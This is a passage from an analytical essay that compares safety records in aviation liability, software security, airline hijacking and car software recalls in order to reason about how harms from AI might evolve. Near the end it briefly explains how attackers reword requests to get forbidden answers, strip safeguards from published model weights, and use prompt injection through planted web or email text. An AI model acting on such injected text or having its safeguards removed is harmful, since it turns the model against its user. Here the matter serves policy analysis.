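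Airlines must carry insurance for these claims, and manufacturers usually buy their own. Insurance makes it more likely that families are paid, but weakens the incentive to be careful unless insurers charge riskier customers more. Insurers may also refuse to pay. Boeing has been in arbitration over insurance coverage for the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row*.

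Boeing settled most of the families' claims, usually for undisclosed sums, but a few went to trial. In August 2026 an Illinois federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer killed in the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) describes a widow hearing Boeing accept full responsibility in open court for the first time, more than seven years after her husband's death.

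The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The total included about $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $244 million. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. After the 2024 blowout, the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and the department later chose not to prosecute. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request, although he disagreed with its decision not to prosecute, according to *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025).

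Shareholders have also struggled to hold Boeing accountable for the blowout. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that investors could not sue as a class over the company's statements about safety (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). A Delaware court dismissed a separate suit against directors and officers (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

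The grounding probably cost Boeing more than all these proceedings. In January 2020 the company put the cost at over $18 billion, mainly compensation to airlines and extra production costs. If every victim's family had received $29 million, the payments would have totaled about $10 billion, and the actual total is probably much lower. Nobody can calculate Boeing's exact final cost, because many settlements are secret and the pandemic cut aircraft orders at the same time.

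### Does liability make flying safer?

Liability should make manufacturers more careful, but it may make customers less careful if they expect someone else to pay for an accident. Economists call this second effect moral hazard. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) measured it using the General Aviation Revitalization Act, a 1994 US law that ended manufacturers' liability for accidents involving aircraft more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats.

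The law is useful for research because the manufacturers had designed and built these aircraft long before their liability ended. A change in accidents at that point would therefore mostly reflect what owners and pilots did. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, controlling for age, model, year and type of use.

| Comparison | Change in an aircraft's yearly chance of an accident |
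|---|---|
| Older aircraft after the 1994 law, relative to younger ones | 11.2% lower |
| Aircraft passing the age of 18 after the law | 11.6% lower |
| Aircraft aged 19 and 17, before and after the law | About 15% lower, but not statistically significant |
| A pretend law in 1987, as a check | No reduction |

Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful when they could no longer sue. They retired more old aircraft and flew much less at night. They also appear to have had more inspections and filed more flight plans. The evidence on inspections and flight plans comes from accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather, because the pilots in those accidents should have taken similar precautions to pilots in general.

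The study measures accidents per aircraft per year, which combines the harm rate with exposure. Some of the improvement came from less flying, and the study's data on hours flown were too coarse to show how much safer each flight became.

The types of accident that fell are also uncertain. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, by an implausible nearly 100%. In the version published in 2012, accidents fell by 13.6% overall, and major accidents without mechanical failure fell too, as Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

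Liability can also harm safety by keeping old products in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that rising liability costs reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% in 1981–2000. Recession and a large stock of used aircraft may explain part of the fall in sales, and therefore part of the rise in the accident rate.

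Neither study shows that manufacturers would build equally safe aircraft without liability. Helland and Tabarrok held design constant, and they warn against applying their result to other products. Their findings suggest that liability works best when it falls on whoever can most easily prevent the accident. For an old private airplane, this is often the pilot, who chooses when to fly and whether to have it inspected. Airline passengers have no such control, and the MAX's pilots could hardly guard against software they had never heard of. The same reasoning applies to dividing liability between the developers and users of AI.

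### Which incentive matters most

The power to withhold or withdraw permission to fly probably matters most. Losing that permission cost Boeing more than the courts did, and it forced a redesign before the aircraft could earn money again. A lawsuit, by contrast, can take seven years while the product stays in use.

But the threat of such losses did not make Boeing careful enough beforehand. Avoiding simulator training was worth $200–400 million on the Southwest contract alone. Risking an $18 billion loss for that saving made financial sense only if the chance of causing a grounding was below about 1 or 2 in 100. Boeing's managers may never have made this calculation, but the saving was immediate and a crash must have seemed remote. The FAA could have prevented the second crash by grounding the plane, but it trusted an optimistic assumption about pilots and lacked test results that Boeing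 held.

The ranking of incentives is tentative because Boeing faced certification, lawsuits, possible prosecution and the risk of grounding at once, and we can't separate their effects using one disaster. The 1994 law let researchers test how private pilots respond to a change in liability, but no study has done the same for airliner manufacturers. The case much more strongly supports the narrower conclusion that a regulator needs the manufacturer's test results as well as the power to stop a product's use.

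## General-purpose software: constant change and little liability

Most software developers change their products constantly, need nobody's permission to release them and usually pay little when those products fail. AI developers work in much the same way, so software's record is the pessimistic forecast for AI. Software failures also usually do less harm than aviation failures. Venture in Security points out that investigators put so much effort into plane crashes because people die in them, whereas a typical data breach is a nuisance to individuals and a cost of doing business to companies. Software companies therefore have less reason to find the underlying cause of every failure.

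### Published flaws and reported losses

The most familiar measure of software security is the number of flaws published in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to 14,287 flaws in 2020, 47,801 in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. The losses that victims of online crime reported to the FBI also grew, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to almost $20.9 billion in 2025, according to CyberScoop.

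Neither figure measures how often software causes harm. The count of published flaws rises when people search harder or keep better records, and a published flaw often comes with a repair. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) traced much of the growth early in the year to record-keeping. GitHub, the code-sharing site, published 4,313 flaws between January and April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it gave CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere.

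Attackers also ignore most published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, compared the number of newly exploited flaws with the number newly published. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Newly exploited flaws still rose by 10% from the previous half-year, but published flaws rose by 45%.

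The FBI's figures mostly measure fraud, which accounted for 85% of the 2025 losses according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). A brochure from the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists $8.6 billion in losses from investment scams and only $435 million from data breaches. Fraud can succeed even when the software works as its developer intended, for example when someone sends their savings to a fake investment adviser.

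Most victims don't report their losses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites an estimate by the centre's head that only 10–12% of US victims filed complaints in 2016. If that share doubled, reported losses could double without any increase in crime. The paper estimates worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even a large change from one year to the next could go undetected.

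The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) comes closer to measuring a harm rate. It estimates that a typical organization's annual chance of a significant security incident rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The median loss per incident, adjusted for inflation, rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches explain some of the increase in incidents, because the study can only count incidents that became public.

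A company-year is also an imperfect unit of exposure, since companies ran much more of their business on software in 2024 than in 2008. A company's chance of an incident grew by about 8.6% a year. If the average company's use of software grew faster than that, the harm from each use fell.

Political scientist Eric Jardine tried to correct for this kind of growth in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015). He divided counts of flaws and attacks from 2008 to 2014 by measures of the internet's size, such as users, websites and data traffic. Several trends that had looked bad, including the trend in new vulnerabilities, looked better after this adjustment. But some of these measures make security look better than it is. Streaming video, for example, adds a great deal of data traffic without giving attackers many more opportunities.

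The record therefore supports the forecast that total harm grows with use much better than it supports any claim that each use has become more dangerous. Better data would help settle the second question. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* recommends that the US government make one federal body responsible for collecting and publishing figures on cyber harm, which would give software something closer to aviation's accident statistics.

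### Why new releases undo earlier repairs

Reliability engineers have a simple explanation of how constant change can keep software from becoming safer. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda proposed one of the earliest software reliability growth models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with *N* faults, that each fault causes failures at the same average rate *φ* per hour of use, and that developers repair a fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. After *i* repairs, the program's failure rate is:

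*λ* = *φ*(*N* − *i*)

Every repair lowers the failure rate by *φ*, so if the developers freeze the code, the rate falls towards zero.

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and each causes one failure per 10,000 hours of use on average. Together they cause 10 failures per 1,000 hours. About 6,900 hours of use will expose half of the faults, and another 6,900 hours will expose half of the rest. Now suppose the developers issue a new release after every 6,900 hours of use, and each release adds 30 new faults.

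| Periods of use completed | Failures per 1,000 hours, frozen code | Failures per 1,000 hours, just after each new release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.25 |
| Many | Close to 0 | 6 |

With new releases, the number of faults just after each release settles at 60, because at that level users expose 30 faults per period and the next release adds 30 more. If each release adds *k* faults and developers repair a share *s* of the faults between releases, the number just after a release settles at *k*/*s*. The developers keep learning from failures, but the failure rate stops falling, so total failures grow with use, as the software base rate predicts.

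Real programs depart from these assumptions. Faults differ greatly in how often they cause trouble, so progress slows once developers have repaired the common ones. Attackers also search for faults instead of meeting them by chance. A fault that ordinary users encounter once in a million hours causes almost no accidents, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day.

Security flaws might therefore not follow the model at all. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether they do in *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006), using fifteen releases of OpenBSD, a free operating system, over seven and a half years. About 61% of the lines of code in the last release predated the first and had not changed since. Of the vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62% were already present when it began.

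Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting these old vulnerabilities less and less often. The improvement was slow, since half of the old vulnerabilities that people found took at least 2.6 years to find. A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, and OpenBSD's developers care about security far more than most. Even so, the study is good evidence that old code can become safer while attackers search it, if developers leave it in place and fix the flaws that people find.

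### The CrowdStrike outage

A single software update can also cause a disaster without any attacker. CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells a program called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows to watch for intrusions. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a routine file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to detect.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, the file relied on 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had never required Falcon to use the missing input, so testing had not exposed the mismatch. A checking tool should have rejected the new file, but it also had an error. When Falcon tried to read the 21st input, it read memory it should not have used and crashed Windows.

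CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then many machines were crashing every time they started, so they couldn't download a fix, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The fault in the 737 MAX appeared on three flights over several months, but a bad software update can reach millions of machines before anyone notices a failure. CrowdStrike made this worse by sending the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

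The company has since begun to release such files in stages and lets customers decide how soon to accept them. This is recursive practice, and the correction should last longer than most software repairs because it applies to every future file, while the repair of a faulty line is useful only as long as that line remains in the program. AI developers could likewise keep a good release procedure when they replace a model, even if what they learned about the old model's behaviour no longer applies.

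### Who paid for it

Customers bore most of the loss. Parametrix, a company that analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of this. CrowdStrike reported that it retained about 97% of its subscription revenue.

Software companies use their licences to limit their liability. A typical licence disclaims any promise that the program will work and caps damages at roughly what the customer paid. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage made it cancel about 7,000 flights and cost it more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, and blamed Delta for recovering more slowly than other airlines.

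People without a contract face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. In much of US law, someone cannot recover a financial loss by suing for negligence or for a defective product unless the product injured someone or damaged other property. Courts developed the rule partly because companies can divide financial risks by contract, and partly because one mistake might otherwise lead to unlimited claims. The rule doesn't block the families of people killed in a crash, but it usually blocks a shop that loses a day's sales because its supplier's computers failed.

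Together, the two rules leave software companies with little liability for most outages. Contracts cap what customers can claim, and people without a contract often have no claim at all. The economic loss rule would not apply to AI harms that involve injury or death, such as a suicide that a chatbot encouraged. An AI agent that deletes a company's records or makes a disastrous purchase is more likely to cause the kind of loss that courts leave to contracts.

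Delta has tried to get around both rules by accusing CrowdStrike of gross negligence and computer trespass. Courts often won't enforce a cap on damages when a company has been grossly negligent. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let the main claims proceed despite CrowdStrike's argument that the economic loss rule barred them, though Delta still had to prove them. But in June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers, ruling that federal law on airline services overrode their claims. The same court dismissed a shareholders' suit in January 2026.

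Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the file on even one computer. Such an argument can succeed even if the whole industry skips the same precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found the owner careless. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

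### What European law changes

The European Union is replacing some of this freedom with legal duties. Its Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024 and covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must do the same for severe security incidents.

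The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Authorities will be able to order unsafe products off the market and fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law is much weaker than type certification because most manufacturers will assess their own products, but regulators' power to order products off the market is similar to the power to ground aircraft.

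The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. To get compensation, an injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't use a licence to escape this liability, and they can be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to be safe.

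The directive would not have helped Delta, because it compensates people, not companies, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use for work. It leaves purely economic loss to national law. So it will probably change the incentives of companies whose software can hurt someone, but do little about outages and breaches that mainly harm businesses. Neither law has been in force long enough for anyone to know whether it reduces harm.

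### Can AI find flaws faster than developers add them?

AI may change software's safety record. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws that the company at first offered it only to selected partners. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used it to find and fix 271 flaws. The number of flaws published each month rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November, and Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with the announcement.

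Security technologist Bruce Schneier predicts in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security) that developers will eventually use AI to find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software, which would give defenders the advantage. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research unit, expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. Both predictions fit the Jelinski–Moranda model, in which a limited stock of old faults eventually runs down.

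Developers have been through something like this before. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They still came to help defenders more than attackers; defenders had better access to the systems under test and paid for much of the tools' development.

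But AI also helps developers write new code, which brings new faults. If developers in the earlier example used AI to repair 90% of faults between releases instead of half, the failure rate just after each release would settle at 3.3 per 1,000 hours instead of 6. But if they also used AI to write so much more code that each release added 90 faults instead of 30, the rate would settle at 10, where it started. Developers can't repair more than 100% of faults, but there is no such limit on how many they add. Schneier's prediction therefore depends on developers checking new code before they release it, so that fewer faults reach users.

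So far, attackers' use of software flaws has grown more slowly than the discovery of them. Hinton reports that published flaws rose 105% over a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. These figures may understate how many of the flaws will eventually be used, because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw. Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

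A published repair protects only the people who install it. Schneier warns that owners never update many systems and can't update others, and that finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one. Firefox is one of the best cases for defenders because it updates itself on most users' computers. But a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer stopped supporting its software years ago. If AI finds old flaws in that software, the hospital could be worse off, because attackers can learn where to look. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing there.

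Such a divide appears to exist already. In Cyentia Institute's figures, the yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for companies with revenue under $100 million but fell by a third or more for those with over $100 billion. The study can't establish why, but larger security budgets are a plausible reason. If so, software has already become safer for organizations that can afford to defend it, and cheap AI tools could extend that improvement to smaller ones.

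Much of the harm would remain even if the code were repaired. The same study found that intruders used valid accounts, often with stolen passwords, in 43–60% of the incidents whose methods it could identify over the past decade. A user can type a password into a fake website even if the browser has no flaws.

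## Aircraft hijacking: adversaries inside aviation

While aircraft were becoming steadily less likely to crash, hijackers attacked the same kinds of aircraft, flown by the same airlines under the same regulators. Hijackings surged for five years, but then US hijackings almost stopped. If adversaries alone were enough to make a technology's safety record follow software's, hijackings should have kept growing along with air travel.

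### The wave of 1968–1972

The first hijacker of a US airliner diverted a Florida flight to Cuba on 1 May 1961. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes counted successful and failed attempts from then until September 1976.

| Period | US airliners | Average per year | Rest of the world | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
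| 1968–1972 | 124 | 25 | 174 | 35 |
| 1973–1976 | 11 | 3 | 56 | 15 |

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) gives yearly figures. It includes private aircraft and groups flights by where they began, so its numbers differ a little from Landes's. Hijackers tried to seize 20 flights from US airports in 1968, 39 in 1969 and only 2 in 1973. Attempts on flights from airports elsewhere rose from 15 in 1968 to 64 in 1970 and fell to 14 in 1975.

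Hijacking was common partly because it was easy and usually ended without bloodshed. In 1969, 96% of US hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, and US policy was to take them there without a fight. By 1968 every airliner carried charts of the Caribbean in case of a detour to Havana, according to Reason's *Skyjackings Like the Egypt Air Takeover Tuesday Were Once Common*. The Cuban government charged airlines an average of $7,500 to return each aircraft. The authorities caught only 15% of the 1968 hijackers within a year.

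The airlines preferred this to searching their customers. Koerner (2013) writes in *The Skies Belong to Us* that they had enough political influence to block any security measure that might inconvenience passengers. The task force on hijacking that the FAA set up in 1969 had to look for solutions that most travellers wouldn't notice. Like the software companies that rushed insecure products to market, the airlines put up with a harm that cost them less than preventing it.

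Successful hijackings also encouraged imitators. Dugan and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Holden, which estimated that each successful US hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts on average. The best-known hijacker of this kind, who called himself D. B. Cooper, parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in November 1971. By Landes's count, seventeen people then tried the same thing and none got away with it. Three died, and the eleven who went to prison received an average of 43 years. Engineers also modified the aircraft so the rear door would not open in flight. The attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, before universal screening began.

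### Which measures worked

From 5 January 1973, US airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. In February, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and the FAA required police at every passenger checkpoint. In Landes's data, every US hijacker after January 1973 was caught.

Landes compared the number of US hijackings in each quarter with the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. Hijackings were less frequent when each of these was higher. He then used the pattern up to 1972 to forecast how many hijackings there would have been if screening had not been introduced and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. His models predicted 41 to 60 more hijackings by September 1976 than the 11 that took place. He attributed a little over half of the reduction to screening people before they boarded, and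 the rest to the greater chance of capture afterwards.

Hijacking might also have been a fad that was ending anyway. Landes tested this by using foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength. His estimates implied that halving foreign hijackings in 1968–1972 would have been accompanied by 19 to 23 fewer in the United States, while raising the capture rate from its average of 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because he had to estimate the chance of capture for the roughly half of quarters that had no hijackings.

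Dugan and colleagues studied more cases, 826 attempts worldwide from 1947 to 1985. They estimated how each policy changed the hazard of hijacking, which is roughly the chance of another attempt on any given day. The table shows their estimates for the early 1973 measures, converted to percentages.

| Type of hijacking | Attempts | Change in hazard after February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | 61% lower |
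| Flights from US airports | 265 | 80% lower |
| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | 48% lower |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | 62% lower |
| Without terrorist aims | 700 | 63% lower |
| With terrorist aims | 123 | 47% lower, but not statistically significant |

An earlier Cuban law, which made hijacking a crime in October 1970, also reduced hijackings to Cuba. A US order for tighter screening in January 1972 did not reduce hijackings from US airports, perhaps because it let airlines choose among several methods and would-be hijackers hardly noticed it. The study can't separate the effect of metal detectors from those of the police and the Cuban agreement, since all three began within a month.

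Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures had no effect on terrorists, but their data show only that the study did not detect one. A 47% fall would be large if it were real, and with so few terrorist hijackings the study could easily have missed it. The difference in effect between terrorists and other hijackers was not statistically significant either.

Screening did not stop ordinary hijackers for good either. Hijacking attempts on flights from US airports rose again, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983. Sandler (2003) says in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that attackers replaced metal guns with plastic ones and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, which metal detectors could not find. US hijackings later fell again, and there were none from 1992 to 1999.

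### Did attackers switch to other targets?

An adaptive adversary, someone who studies a defence and changes method to defeat it, may also give up on aircraft and attack something else. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for this shift in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model that could detect whether a fall in one type of attack came with a rise in another. In Sandler's later summary of the results, metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations.

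Fortifying US embassies from 1976 seems to have had a similar effect. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassins killed more diplomats and soldiers outside the walls. Most hijackings ended without deaths, so a switch from hijacking to assassination could increase total harm even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime prevention, describes a review that combined five studies of airport security. The review found that, on average, hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968–1988, so they are not really independent.

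The switch was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Sandler puts the worldwide average before 1973 at over 16 hijackings per quarter, or more than 64 a year. Dugan and colleagues found only 123 terrorist hijackings in nearly four decades, so most of the people whom screening deterred must have had other aims. Someone who wanted to get to Havana for free was unlikely to turn to assassination. Political violence may also have been rising in the 1970s for other reasons, and that rise could appear as displacement in a model that tests for a change around 1973.

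Harsher laws did much less than checkpoints. Sandler reports that UN agreements against hijacking had no detectable effect on the number of attacks. Two 1984 US laws that raised penalties for hostage-taking and offered rewards for catching terrorists had no detectable effect either. Most attacks on Americans happened abroad, where the United States depended on other governments to hand over suspects. The Cuban measures were different because they closed the hijackers' main refuge.

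### September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four US airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Just under 3,000 people died. Nobody had hijacked a flight from a US airport since 1991, except for one man, whom police caught in 2000 before his plane took off. A forecast based on the number of recent hijackings would have put the danger close to zero.

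Sandler's figures for all international terrorism show the same problem. Attacks fell from 426 in 2000 to 348 in 2001, while deaths rose from 405 to 3,572. The previous worst year since 1968 was 1985, with 825 deaths. The September 11 attacks killed about as many people as international terrorists had killed in the previous twelve years.

The defences were built for hijackers who wanted to bargain or escape. The 9/11 Commission found that the checkpoint detectors were set to react to at least as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun contains, but the hijackers used knives. A profiling system flagged several of them, which affected only how the airline handled their checked bags. Crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers and land the aircraft safely, which had been good advice for decades.

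The same mistaken assumption about hijackers' aims weakened the screening, the profiling and the crews' response, so these defences did not fail independently. An attacker can look for a shared weakness like this, which chance events would rarely expose.

Some people had already thought of deliberately crashing a hijacked plane. In November 1972, the hijackers of a Southern Airways jet threatened to crash it into a nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A news story reposted on This Modern World quotes an FAA warning from the spring of 2001 that hijackers who wanted a spectacular suicide would probably prefer a domestic flight. The agency did not act on the idea with much urgency, partly because hijackings had been so rare. A forecaster could not have found this type of failure in any accident record, because it was the first of its kind.

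Even the economic case for screening had left out harm to people on the ground. In 1978 Landes estimated that screening cost $3.2–9.3 million for each hijacking it prevented. He reckoned that this would be worthwhile if being hijacked cost the average passenger between about $77,000 and $219,000. This was a sensible way to weigh the hijackings of his time.

Passengers on the fourth aircraft adapted fastest. They learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought back, and their plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field. The attack had depended on passengers expecting to survive if they sat still, and after that morning passengers no longer expected that. The government took over passenger screening, put more armed marshals on flights and required reinforced cockpit doors that crews keep locked.

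No hijackers have repeated the attack. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings, once relatively common, are rare today* reports more than 305 hijackings worldwide in 1968–1972 and three, none fatal, in 2021. With so few attempts, researchers can't tell from the record which measure mattered most. *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking* estimates how likely each layer of security is to deter, detect or disrupt an attempt, but such estimates depend heavily on judgment.

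The remaining deliberate attacks have been few but deadly, and two in 2015 did not require anyone to break into a cockpit. In March, a Germanwings co-pilot used the reinforced door to lock out his captain and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Seven months later, a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Egypt, killing 224.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Attackers who never board an aircraft have had more success against aviation's defences. Satellite navigation signals are weak, so a transmitter on the ground or on a ship can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give an aircraft a false position (spoofing). Crews notice jamming almost at once, but spoofing can make their instruments give false readings without setting off a warning.

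IATA says reports of jamming rose by 67% from 2023 to 2025 and reports of spoofing by 193%. Reports can increase because pilots become more willing to make them, so aircraft's own recordings are better evidence. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives these as a rate.

| Year | Losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
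| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate doubled in four years, so more flying alone does not explain the growth. It rose by 43% from 2023 to 2025, a smaller increase than in reports of jamming, and barely changed in the last year. Some losses have other causes, such as solar storms, and the figures do not yet measure spoofing separately.

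Loss of signal is a hazard rather than an accident, since pilots can fall back on radio beacons, instruments that track the aircraft's own motion, and directions from air traffic control. IATA says these backups keep flights safe. But interference can also disable collision-avoidance equipment or trigger false warnings to pull up, and receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover. In 2022 spoofing near Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO found in 2026 that the FAA cannot detect interference in real time and can investigate only after someone reports it.

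IATA names military forces as the main source of deliberate interference. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, links disruption to Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026 to a Russian ship. Airport checkpoints cannot stop a navy from jamming signals, and police will not arrest its crew. Aviation has the same regulators and safety culture that it had against hijackers, but it has not reduced the rate of interference.

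### How far this carries over to AI

Hijackings fell sharply because everyone who boarded had to pass through a checkpoint, and because a hijacker who failed usually went to prison. AI companies that run models on their own servers also have a kind of checkpoint, because they can log or refuse any request and close the account that sent it. But the attacker often risks little more than losing the account. Unlike a hijacker, who had one chance, someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot can reword the request hundreds of times.

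The checkpoint disappears if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run a copy and remove its safeguards. Attackers can also avoid the checkpoint by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user's wishes. They don't need an account with the AI company to do this.

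Attackers are even harder to capture, because many work from countries that won't extradite them. Tougher penalties alone may therefore do as little as the US laws of 1984 did. An agreement like the one with Cuba could help, but only if the governments that shelter attackers want one.

Low counts of serious AI misuse are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, just as Concorde's clean record was before its crash. They are even weaker evidence about the risk from a method of misuse that nobody has used.

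Some misuse of AI still requires services or materials that can be controlled. A fraudster needs a bank account to receive the money, and someone who uses a model to design a pathogen needs laboratory materials to make it. Banks and suppliers can check customers regardless of which AI model they used, and a customer who fails the check may have given a real name and address.

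## Software recalls in cars and medical devices

Makers of cars and medical devices change their software often, as software companies do. But they must also report safety defects to a regulator and correct them, and they can be sued for injuries. If regulation is enough to bring harm rates down, the rates for these products should fall as aviation's did, even though the designs keep changing.

### How a car recall works

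In the US, carmakers certify for themselves that each model meets federal standards, whereas the FAA approves an airliner's design before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for problems once cars are on the market. A carmaker begins a recall, the formal correction or withdrawal of a defective product, when it decides that one of its models has a safety defect. It must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and then has 60 days to notify owners, even if the free repair isn't ready.

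Manufacturers start most recalls, but NHTSA can investigate a defect and press for a recall. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the agency influenced 12% of recalls in 2025, but these covered half of the recalled vehicles and parts.

Owners traditionally had to take a recalled car to a dealer, and many never did. For recalls issued from 2014 to 2024, average completion rates ranged from 61.5% to 73.4%. *Automotive Software Recalls* (Warren, 2025) reports that remote updates, which a carmaker sends over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, consistently achieve completion rates of 95% or more. *Auto Software Recalls Approach Record For 6th Straight Year* (Tengler, 2025) cites estimates of $66.50 per vehicle for a remote update and $500 for an average recall.

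A remote repair is still legally a recall if it corrects a safety defect. After Tesla changed its driver-assistance software in 2021 without filing a recall, NHTSA reminded the company of this rule in a letter that Teslarati quotes. Recalls that carmakers could fix at least partly by remote update covered 2.0 million vehicles in 2021, 6.8 million in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025, about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year.

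### How many car recalls involve software

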